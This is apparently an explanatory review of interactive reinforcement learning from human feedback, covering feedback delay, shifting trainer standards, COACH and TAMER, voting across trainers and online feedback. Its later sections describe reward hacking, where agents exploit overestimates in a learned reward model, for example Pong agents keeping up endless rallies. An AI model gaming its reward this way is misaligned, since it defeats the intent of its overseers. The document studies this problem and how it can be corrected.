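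Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert human player's after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Earlier deep reinforcement learning systems had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even with days of training. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which didn't learn to play usefully in that time.

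The trainers had played only two games each, so they weren't hard to beat, but the expert was a tougher comparison. The experiment provides little evidence about the delay density, because Warnell and colleagues tried only one and blamed the original TAMER's failure on its simple weighted sum, which couldn't handle raw images. Mistimed scores may also matter unusually little in Bowling. The character often keeps moving in one direction for many frames, and the player has little to do while the ball rolls, so a score matched to the wrong frame may well still be credited to the right action.

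### Moving the score back by a fixed time

A simpler option is to assume that the trainer always takes the same time to react, and to credit each score to whatever the agent was doing $d$ steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues did this when they ran COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they set $d$ to 6, or about 0.2 seconds. They estimated that people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, so this shift is right only for the fastest reactions.

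COACH reaches the earlier actions with an eligibility trace, a running record of what the agent has done in which older actions gradually fade:

$$e_t = \lambda\,e_{t-1} + g_{t-d}.$$

Here $g_{t-d}$ is the adjustment to the policy that would make the action from $d$ steps ago more likely, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. When a score arrives, the program adjusts the policy along the whole trace, in proportion to the score. An action from 0.8 seconds ago is 18 steps older than the one the shift picks out, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ it gets 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, as much credit. A slow trainer's score therefore still credits the intended action, but later actions get more credit.

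The trainer could also choose a much longer trace, which suits a score meant for a whole sequence of actions. The buttons for +1 and −1 used $\lambda = 0.95$, but a third button gave +4 with $\lambda = 0.9999$, so an action from two minutes earlier still got 70% of full credit. The trainer, who was one of the authors, first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then led it to a cylinder with the ball and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this because it had no way to reward a long sequence of actions.

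Arumugam and colleagues' Deep COACH adapts COACH to deep neural networks. They found that a shift of one step, just over a second, worked for Minecraft. This is about five times the delay in COACH. With $\lambda = 0.35$, about 65% of the credit goes to the action one step back, 23% to the one before it and 8% to the one before that. Each score also closes the current window of at most 10 steps, and the next window starts empty, so no action gets credit from two scores. This avoids the overlap that had caused problems in Deep TAMER. The agent needed 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than 100 scores to learn to patrol the room.

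*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also assumed a constant delay, but its trainers scored continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. With a continuous score, an error in the assumed delay affects only the moments around a change in the score. If the trainer's rating stays the same for 3 seconds at a time and the assumed delay is off by 0.3 seconds, about 10% of the actions get the wrong score. With a single button press, the same error could assign the whole score to the wrong action.

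### What happens if the program ignores the delay

A program that ignores the delay assigns every score to the latest action. This is harmless if the agent keeps doing the same thing, but can reverse the meaning of the scores if its behaviour alternates.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a program in place of a person to score an agent in an 8-by-8 maze. The program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its scores arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.

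Imagine that the agent in this maze steps towards the goal, then away from it, over and over. A score that is one step late lands on the opposite kind of move, while a score that is on time or two steps late lands on the right kind. If the program ignores the delay, the average score for a step towards the goal is therefore 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and for a step away it is +0.2. The agent learns to avoid the goal. The same calculation for other ways of assigning the scores gives:

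| How the program assigns a score | Average for a step towards the goal |
|---|---|
| All to the latest action | −0.20 |
| Equally to the last three actions | −0.07 |
| To the last three actions, by the true probabilities | +0.04 |
| All to the action one step back | +0.20 |

A correct delay density barely separates the two moves here. A fixed shift does better because most of the delays are exactly one step. Stepping back and forth is an extreme case, though, and a shift would do worse if the delays varied more.

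DQN-TAMER spreads each score equally over the last three actions. It estimates the trainer's scores and the maze's long-term reward separately, and adds the two estimates only to choose an action. The scores count for less as training goes on, so a misplaced score can mislead the agent early on without corrupting what it learns from the maze.

In Arakawa and colleagues' plotted results, an agent that simply added the scores to the maze's reward learned better than one without a trainer when there was no delay, and about equally well when there was. Ignoring the delay therefore wasted the feedback but wasn't harmful on average, although they write that it can make human feedback "totally 'negative'" in its effects. DQN-TAMER did better than both agents, even though its assumed density was wrong. That is encouraging, but every real delay fell within the range it assumed, which nobody can guarantee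 with a human trainer.

### How late trainers really are

Researchers have made very different assumptions about people's delays.

| Method | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | TurtleBot | 0.2 to 0.8 s, all equally likely |
| COACH | TurtleBot | 0.2 s, with a trace for older actions |
| Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling | 0.2 to 4 s, all equally likely |
| Deep TAMER | Minecraft | 0.2 to 2 s, all equally likely |
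| Deep COACH | Minecraft | Just over 1 s, with a trace for older actions |

Some of this variation may be real. In Bowling, a trainer who wants to judge the aim may wait until the ball reaches the pins, which takes much longer than noticing that a robot has turned the wrong way. *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training* (Navidi, 2020) suggests that the delay depends on the trainer's personality and knowledge, the complexity of the task and the ambiguity of the actions, but gives no measurements. Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested how quickly each of their 50 participants could click when a screen changed colour, but used the same delay for everyone. A reflex test also doesn't measure the time it takes to decide whether the behaviour was good.

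Direct measurements of the time between an action and a live score are hard to find, even in recent work. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from people who step in to correct a robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when a person would take hold of a robot arm from the way it moved. Adding the timing to the direction of the person's first push helped the program infer where the person wanted the arm to go, but the timing added little once the person had finished the correction and let go. If people's timing depends on how the robot moves, no single delay density can be right for all of its behaviour.

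The delay may also change as the agent improves, but the direction isn't clear. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. Zhu and colleagues expect the opposite, because people who trust an agent may give it time to correct itself. In their driving experiments, some people noticed the car slowly going wrong and waited to see if it would recover. Either way, a density that fits at the start of training could be wrong by the end.

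Late intervention made learning worse when Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid, with a program in place of the human expert. With the same amount of data, the agent's reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. Misplaced credit could explain the drop, but so could the fact that an expert who steps in late demonstrates how to escape from a bad situation but not how to avoid it.

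The researchers addressed this by asking people how late they had been. After taking over the simulated car, the person graded the delay on a four-level scale, from stepping in after a minor mistake to being too late to prevent a crash. The program then learned from comparisons, counting driving that had led to a takeover as worse than driving that hadn't, as long as the person had been at least as tolerant of errors in the first case. With this method, 34% of highway drives ended in failure, compared with 85% when the agent only imitated the person's driving. The failure rate rose to 58% when the researchers replaced people's own grades with the level of delay they had been told to aim for. A rough grade was therefore useful, even though people may not be able to say how many tenths of a second they took. Collecting the grades required an extra answer for each of more than 2,200 takeovers.

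### When the policy changes before the score arrives

A live agent keeps learning while the trainer is reacting. In the Bowling experiment, a delay of 4 seconds left time for about eight updates from the replay buffer and three from new scores, so the policy had changed slightly by the time the score for its earlier behaviour arrived.

Whether a change in the policy matters depends on what the program learns from the score. Deep TAMER learns to predict the trainer's opinion of an action in a particular situation, and that opinion is still valid after the policy changes if the trainer's standard hasn't changed. COACH and Deep COACH adjust the policy directly, so they need to allow for the change. Deep COACH stores the probability that the policy gave to each action when it was taken, and multiplies the action's credit by the new probability divided by the old one. If the probability has risen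 from 0.2 to 0.6, the action counts three times as much, because the current policy would choose it three times as often. The correction is only approximate, because the theory behind it requires the agent to choose actions at random according to these probabilities, while Deep COACH always takes the most likely action so that the trainer can follow what it is doing.

Slowing the agent down helps with both the delay and the changing policy. Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft's clock to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainer time to react. If the robot with half-second actions were slowed by the same factor, each action would last 2.5 seconds. Deep TAMER's range would then cover two actions instead of eight, with weights of 0.61 and 0.39, but the trainer would have to spend five times as long.

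The designer could instead leave the agent's speed alone and make each update smaller, as the theory of delayed feedback recommends. But Arumugam and colleagues warn that trainers become frustrated if their scores have no visible effect, and will probably give up if they have to repeat themselves too often. They designed Deep COACH to keep the probabilities of different actions close together, so that a few scores can quickly change which one the agent prefers, even if those scores are misplaced.

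## When the person's standard changes during training

Even a score credited to the right action can mislead the agent, because the same action may earn praise early in training and criticism later. Someone teaching a robot to fetch a cup might praise it on Monday for driving to the kitchen and stopping there, then scold it on Friday for doing the same thing. A reward model that averages the two scores learns neither standard, as in the search task described earlier.

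### Four reasons why a score changes

The trainer may be comparing the robot with its own recent behaviour. Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the score for the same action depends on how the agent has been behaving. The trainer may instead have planned from the start to demand more as the week went on. They may also be tired and no longer watching closely, or somebody else may have taken over.

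How the program should handle a change in the trainer's standard depends on the cause. If the trainer has deliberately raised the standard, the program should give more weight to later scores. If the trainer is tired, it should give more weight to earlier ones. If there are two trainers, it should keep their scores separate. If the trainer scores each action relative to the agent's recent behaviour, the program should stop treating the score as a fixed property of the action.

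When a person gives fewer scores as training goes on, the number of scores alone doesn't show why. People in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scored more steps early in training, then far fewer. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses this kind of decline in connection with fatigue, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that satisfied trainers would also score less as the agent improved. The two researchers who trained the Minecraft agent of Arumugam and colleagues seem to have been satisfied rather than tired, since they gave more scores when the agent briefly forgot how to patrol the room and almost none once it was walking correctly again.

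A better test would show the trainer the same recorded clip several times during training and change one thing at a time.

| Cause | What should happen to the repeated clip's score | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with recent behaviour | Falls as the agent improves | Rises again if the agent is made worse for a while |
| Deliberately rising standard | Falls and stays down, even if the agent gets worse | Matches a plan the trainer wrote down beforehand |
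| Fatigue or inattention | Becomes erratic or drifts towards zero, for good and bad clips alike | Recovers after a break, with the agent unchanged |
| Change of trainer | Jumps at the handover | Both trainers score the same clips and differ |

The top two rows are the hardest to separate because a trainer can also plan to score improvement, as professional animal trainers do. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three of these trainers' techniques: giving less praise for a good action as it becomes a habit, giving bigger scores for bigger improvements, and praising a mediocre action while it is still progress but punishing it afterwards.

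### The virtual dog experiment

The main evidence for policy-dependent feedback comes from an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, who asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three.

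Each participant watched the dog make three runs and scored every step on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the scores had no effect on it. In the first two runs, its performance was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third run, its performance was alright for every group, and the researchers compared the groups' scores for its first step.

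| Group | First two runs | Third run | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People praised the step if the dog had been bad before and criticised it otherwise. Each group's scores differed significantly from zero (p < 0.05 for improving and degrading, p < 0.01 for steady). The improving group also differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

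Fatigue can't explain the result, because all three groups scored the same step after the same number of runs. But the experiment doesn't show whether people compared the two behaviours spontaneously or were deliberately rewarding progress. The labels may also have mattered, because someone who hears that their dog is "bad" may expect little of it, whatever it does. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the test covers one step in one small task. The improving group's mean is so far below its median that some people in the group must have given clearly negative scores.

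Later work still relies heavily on this experiment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, published nine years later, cites it as showing that human feedback is policy-dependent and is better described as an advantage than as a reward.

### Scores as advantages

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent usually does in that situation:

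$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward, so it is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over all actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each one in $s$.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Early in training, the agent picks the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so $V$ = 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Later, it has learned to pick the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so $V$ = 9 + 0.25 = 9.25.

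| Action | Worth | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.75 | −9.25 |
| Middle | 5 | 4.25 | −4.25 |
| Best | 10 | 9.25 | 0.75 |

The middle action is still worth 5, but a trainer who scores by advantage praises it at first and later punishes it just as strongly. A model that averages the two scores learns that the action is worth about zero. Praise for the best action shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75 as that action becomes routine. All three of the animal trainers' techniques therefore follow from this formula.

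Averaging can preserve the order of the actions. With equal numbers of early and late scores for each action, the three averages are −5, 0 and 5, which is the correct order. The order can become wrong when the mix of early and late scores differs between actions. Suppose the agent has received 4.25 five times for the middle action and 9.25 five times for the best one. It then settles on the best action and gets 0.75 each time. After eight of these scores, the best action's average is 4.02, below the middle action's 4.25, so an agent that picks the highest average switches to the worse action.

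The dog experiment only partly fits the formula. A dog that always takes the same detour has an advantage of zero for taking it again, because it is doing what it usually does. Yet the steady group gave −18.3. These participants may have been comparing the dog's route with the one they wanted as well as with its past routes, or they may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored them twice.

### How COACH learns from advantages

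MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from scores whose standard changes during training. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected they turned out. COACH keeps the actor but replaces the critic's estimates with the person's scores.

The update comes from a standard result about how the expected return $\rho$ changes when the policy's parameters $\theta$ change:

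$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a).$$

The weight $d(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Subtracting the same number from every $Q$ value in a state therefore doesn't change the policy gradient. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ replaces $Q$ with the advantage.

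The agent can't try every action in every state before each update, so it learns from the action it has just taken. Frequent actions would then get too many updates, and the program corrects for this by dividing by the action's probability. With the trainer's score $f$ in place of the advantage, and $\alpha$ as the size of the step, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f.$$

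Suppose the beginner from the example has one adjustable preference per action, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. When it tries the middle action and the trainer gives 4.25, the probability of that action rises from 5% to 7.2%, and that of the worst action drops from 90% to 87%. If the trainer later gives the middle action −4.25, its probability falls again. The program doesn't need to reconcile the two scores, because it stores no estimate of the action's value. A score of 0 changes nothing, so the agent keeps a learned habit when the trainer stops giving scores.

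The researchers compared COACH with a simplified TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future rewards. In place of a person, a program that judges by a known reward scored agents in an 8-by-5 grid with a row of cells to avoid. Each combination ran 99 times.

| What the synthetic trainer scored | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal or entering a bad cell | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with a trace for earlier actions |
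| Each correct action | Poor: went in circles | Best | Nearly as good |
| The advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each method did best with the type of score its designers had assumed. COACH tolerated other types of score best, which matters because nobody knows in advance how a particular person will score. In the last row, however, the synthetic trainer read the agent's exact policy from the program, which no human trainer can do.

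### Praise that made a robot stop obeying

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a TurtleBot in five behaviours: following a ball, hiding from it, approaching it when far away and retreating when close, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and, as described earlier, finding the cylinder. Training each behaviour took less than two minutes, including checking that it worked. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the other two. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, then drifted off course.

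The researchers then set up a case where praise reliably made TAMER unlearn a correct behavior. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large score. They also trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

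This happens because TAMER treats a score as a measurement. Suppose its model predicted 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward. If the person then gives staying a +1, the score is 2 less than predicted. If the program corrects 60% of that error, its prediction for staying drops to 1.8, which is below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

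The robot study is more a demonstration than a fair comparison of COACH and TAMER. One of the authors trained the robot and deliberately gave less praise as it improved, which suits COACH and harms TAMER. A trainer who gave +3 every time the robot stayed still would not have caused the unlearning.

Deep COACH reintroduced some of the problem. Arumugam and colleagues tested it in a Minecraft task where the agent had to walk to a gold block. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reliably reached the block after a few attempts, but the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not correct it. In the patrol task, Deep COACH briefly forgot what it had learned, which the researchers traced to updates from its replay buffer. Deep TAMER forgot permanently in some runs.

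Replaying old scores is risky if they are advantages. Deep COACH corrects for changes in the agent's action probabilities, but it doesn't update the scores. If the trainer praised the middle action when the agent was a beginner, that praise stays in the buffer even when the trainer would now punish the same action.

### When COACH settles on a good policy

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that if the scores equal the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens if the trainer scores differently. They also proposed a variant, E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and keeps full credit for all earlier actions in the attempt.

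| Type of score | What the trainer gives | Original COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The task's reward for that step | Converges, but perhaps to a worse policy | Converges |
| Policy | 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy, 0 otherwise | Converges, but perhaps to a worse policy | Converges |
| Advantage | How much better the action is than usual | Should converge | Converges |

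Original COACH can go wrong because it ignores the discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, going left earns 4 immediately and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if $4 + 10\gamma > 10$, which means $\gamma > 0.6$. COACH always goes left because it acts as if $\gamma$ were 1.

For reward scores, the proof shows that E-COACH's average update is in the direction that increases the expected return, so it ends at a local optimum or at a saddle point, a flat spot that is not an optimum. Advantage scores work because the advantages of later actions average zero under the agent's current policy and drop out of the sum. They also remove the incentive to pace back and forth, because once the agent usually does this, its scores for pacing average zero.

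The proof for policy scores relies on the hidden assumption that an agent that always acts correctly earns a 1 on every step forever, so any mistake reduces its reward. If scoring stops at the goal, an agent can earn more by pacing near the goal than by reaching it, as in the earlier example of the dog and the biscuits. The guarantee then fails, even though the person scores every action honestly.

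Shah and colleagues also tested the three types of score in a 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all of them, whereas TAMER did poorly with rewards and struggled with advantages. Q-learning's success with advantages seems to conflict with the 14% failure rate that MacGlashan and colleagues saw. But Shah and colleagues ran each agent only ten times, and an agent with a 14% failure rate has more than a 20% chance of succeeding in all ten runs.

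### Can a trainer tell what the agent usually does?

A trainer has to know the agent's policy to score by advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require the trainer to "peer inside" the agent, and that real trainers can only estimate its policy from its actions.

People seem to be good at seeing overall progress. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time and correctly showed which was ahead at each stage. They were less reliable at judging why the robots did things. In an earlier set of interviews, people credited an agent with goals it didn't have, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible" when its reward did not include safety.

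It is harder to tell whether a particular update helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small board. After each round of corrections, the program picked a new policy from a set trained in advance. Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. When the new policy was worse across a range of boards, 42% of their choices were right, below the 50% expected from guessing. On a board chosen to show the biggest difference between the policies, 72.7% of choices were right. A live trainer's situation is closer to the first, since the trainer sees the agent wherever it happens to be.

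Misjudging the agent's general level may do less harm than these results suggest, because COACH's update works with any baseline that is the same for every action. Suppose a trainer wrongly thinks the beginner already picks the best action 90% of the time, and so gives the worst, middle and best actions scores of −9.25, −4.25 and 0.75. The middle action's score is negative, but the agent's usual choice scores even lower. The updates are noisier than with the correct scores, but on average they are exactly the same.

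This protection disappears if the trainer doesn't score everything. If they ignore the worst action because they are used to it, and score only the other two, the average update makes the middle action less likely and the worst one more likely. People skip many steps, so a wrong estimate of the policy can still lead to updates that favor worse actions. Deep COACH also makes the policy harder to estimate, because it always takes its most likely action while keeping the probabilities close together. With three actions, the one the agent always takes may have a probability only slightly above a third.

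### Comparing scores only with their neighbours

A program can avoid modelling how the standard changes by comparing scores given so close together that the standard has had little time to change. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers generally consider relative judgements more stable than absolute ones. Ji and Chen used this idea in Pref-GUIDE, which turns live scores into comparisons after the trainer has left.

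The program slides a window over the recording, ten scores (five seconds) at a time, and compares every pair of clips in the window. It marks the higher-scoring clip as better, or records a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1). A reward model then learns from these comparisons in the usual way. If the trainer becomes stricter about everything over ten minutes, as in the earlier example of the morning and afternoon scores, the comparisons within each window stay the same.

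Each window of ten scores contains 45 pairs and moves one score at a time, so 1,200 scores yield 53,595 comparisons. Only 10,755 of these are different pairs, and none adds any human judgement beyond the original scores. A pair of adjacent clips appears in up to nine windows, while a pair at opposite ends of a window appears in only one, so the method gives most weight to the pairs that differ least. No window directly compares behaviour from the first minute with behaviour from the ninth. If an agent only explores early on and only heads for the target later, the model's ranking of the two behaviours depends on how it generalises.

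Ji and Chen tested the reward models by continuing to train agents without the trainer. This lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, two games where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The baseline was GUIDE, which fits a model directly to the scores. With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, learning from comparisons worked better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Performance also dropped when the researchers removed either the window or the margin for ties.

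### Drift or noise?

Ji and Chen's case that standards shift rests partly on plots of the scored clips. They used a neural network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, placed similar clips close together on a two-dimensional map, and coloured each point by its score. If people scored consistently, neighbouring points should have similar colours, but for most people they didn't. They also picked clips at least 100 steps apart that looked nearly identical, and found that people had given them very different scores.

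The plots show that scores are inconsistent, but not that they drift. A trainer with a fixed standard would produce the same mixture of colours if they often scored carelessly, or if they reacted late and their scores were attached to the wrong clips. Clips that look alike may also deserve different scores. Searching a corner is sensible the first time but a waste of time the second, and a three-frame clip doesn't show whether the agent has already searched there.

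The timing of scores can help distinguish drift from noise. Suppose a trainer scores near-identical clips twice in the first minute and twice in the ninth. Scores of 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, in that order, suggest drift, whereas 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 suggest noise. Ji and Chen could use their existing data to test whether the gap between the scores of look-alike clips grows with the time between them. The benefit of the window is better evidence for drift than the plots are, but it may instead arise because people leave the slider in place until something catches their attention. Differences within five seconds would then reflect a deliberate reaction, while differences over ten minutes mostly would not.

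*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how to separate drift from noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and secretly included one idea both times. That idea's average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.12). Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points in one person's rating would clearly exceed the noise. The results are stronger evidence for noise than for drift, despite the paper's title.

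The repeated idea was still useful as a check. Between the two rounds of ratings, the researchers had tuned an AI system to the first round, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 higher than the earlier ones. The repeated idea's score rose by more than that even though the idea hadn't changed, so they could not attribute any of the increase to the tuning. Someone training an agent could run the same check by repeating a few clips, which would take a few seconds each.

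### When trainers disagree

A change of trainer can look like drift if the program pools everyone's scores. Comparisons within one person's recording remove differences in generosity, but not differences in what people want or how carefully they watch. Ji and Chen's second method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, handles the remaining differences by training a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and combining the models' votes on every pair of clips. If 30 models rate the first clip higher, 10 rate the second higher and 10 produce a tie, the first clip gets a label of 0.7. A final reward model learns from these labels.

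Voting gave the best results in all three games, both with the top 15 people and with all 50. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. The comparison with GUIDE is uneven because each GUIDE model learned from one person, while the voting model drew on 50. A fairer comparison is with one model trained on everybody's pooled comparisons, which did better than voting in Bowling and worse in the other two games. Voting therefore helps in the harder tasks for reasons beyond the amount of data. Labels that recorded the size of the majority also worked better than labels that recorded only which clip had won.

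The 15 people with the lowest cognitive test scores made up 30% of the group and supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes. Their models matched the majority almost as often as anyone else's, even though agents trained on one person's feedback had done better when that person was among the 15 with the highest test scores. A weak trainer's feedback may therefore contain a usable signal that is too noisy to train an agent on its own.

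Giving more scores does not make up for scoring inconsistently. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a synthetic trainer gave advice and how consistent the advice was. Consistency affected the agent's reward much more than frequency did. Extra advice made little difference, and slightly reduced the reward when the advice was inconsistent.

Voting suits these games because everyone has the same goal, finding the treasure, so a minority opinion is probably a mistake. But Cobot's users in LambdaMOO wanted different things from it. A majority vote would have produced a steadier reward, but Cobot might never have done a roll call for the user who loved them.

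## Why judgements go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes

A trainer's judgements can go out of date even if the trainer's standard never changes. Suppose a trainer has only seen a robot waiter walk slowly and has always scored faster walking higher. The reward model learns that faster is better. Later the robot learns to run and spills the drinks, but the model still predicts a high reward because nobody has scored running. The old scores are still correct for slow walking, which the robot no longer does.

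The usual remedy is online feedback, in which the trainer keeps judging what the agent does now. The argument for it has five steps.

1. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the trainer has judged.
2. Training moves the agent away from that behaviour.
3. Some of the model's predictions for unfamiliar behaviour are too high.
4. The agent finds those predictions, because training favours whatever raises the predicted reward.
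5. New judgements of the agent's current behaviour are needed to correct them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar argument and adds that a person who spots this kind of reward hacking can correct it.

### Why more early judgements may not help

Suppose the trainer's score for walking at $x$ metres per second is $4x - x^2$, which peaks at 2 metres per second and is negative above 4. Suppose also that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the trainer scores speeds between 0 and 1, the best line is $3x + 0.17$. At 5 metres per second it predicts 15.2, but the trainer would give −5. Collecting more scores for slow walking would not change the line.

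Scores for speeds between 4 and 5 would produce a line that slopes down, so the robot would slow down. Scores for speeds around 2 would produce a flat line, and the robot would have no reason to change speed. The model is never accurate for all speeds at once, but it points the robot in the right direction if the trainer keeps scoring the current speed.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the general version. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on behaviour from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best parameters for the starting policy $\pi_1$ and $\theta^*$ the best for the current policy $\pi_i$. Then

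$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

More judgements of the starting policy cannot close the gap, because even an unlimited number of them leads to $\theta^\circ$. The gap vanishes if the model is flexible enough to match the trainer's judgements exactly. For example, a model that could fit curves would learn the right curve from slow walking alone, given enough accurate scores.

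### How an agent finds the errors

The agent can go wrong even if the model doesn't overestimate rewards on average. Suppose an agent can choose between one familiar behaviour worth 1 and 100 unfamiliar ones worth 0. The model is right about the familiar behaviour, but its errors on the others are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 100 predictions will typically be about 2.5, so the agent picks a worthless behaviour.

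If the trainer rejects that behaviour, the agent moves on to the next overestimated one. About 16 of the 100 look better than the familiar behaviour, so the trainer may have to reject all 16 before the agent settles on the right one. The trainer needs fewer rejections if each one also lowers the predictions for similar behaviours.

Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. The agent avoids behaviour that the reward model underrates, so the trainer never sees it. Online feedback therefore works better against reward hacking than against missed opportunities, unless the agent sometimes tries behaviour that the model rates poorly.

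### The first large test

Christiano and colleagues tested online feedback on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent, even blanking out the score on the game screens. Contractors read a short description of each task before comparing clips. The reward model averaged the predictions of several neural networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons.

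On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic trainer, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The Atari results were more mixed. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent trained on their comparisons in Q*bert never got past the first level. The one in the driving game Enduro did better than an agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons came close to those trained on the true score in Pong and BeamRider, but never caught up in Breakout or Space Invaders.

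Christiano and colleagues then tested whether the timing of the judgements mattered by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. They used about as many as before, all from the synthetic trainer. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the clips used to train the reward model probably contained many lost points and few won ones.

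A synthetic trainer never tires or raises its standard, so a shifting standard can't explain this failure. But the early clips came from an agent that acted at random, which is the hardest case for early judgements. An agent that starts out competent would give the trainer more useful clips. The experiments also included only five runs per robot task and three per game.

Even with online feedback, the researchers trained the reward model for the Atari games on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

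### Reusing a finished reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a reward model that had successfully trained one agent could train another. In each of nine games, the first agent began by imitating an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons along the way. The researchers froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

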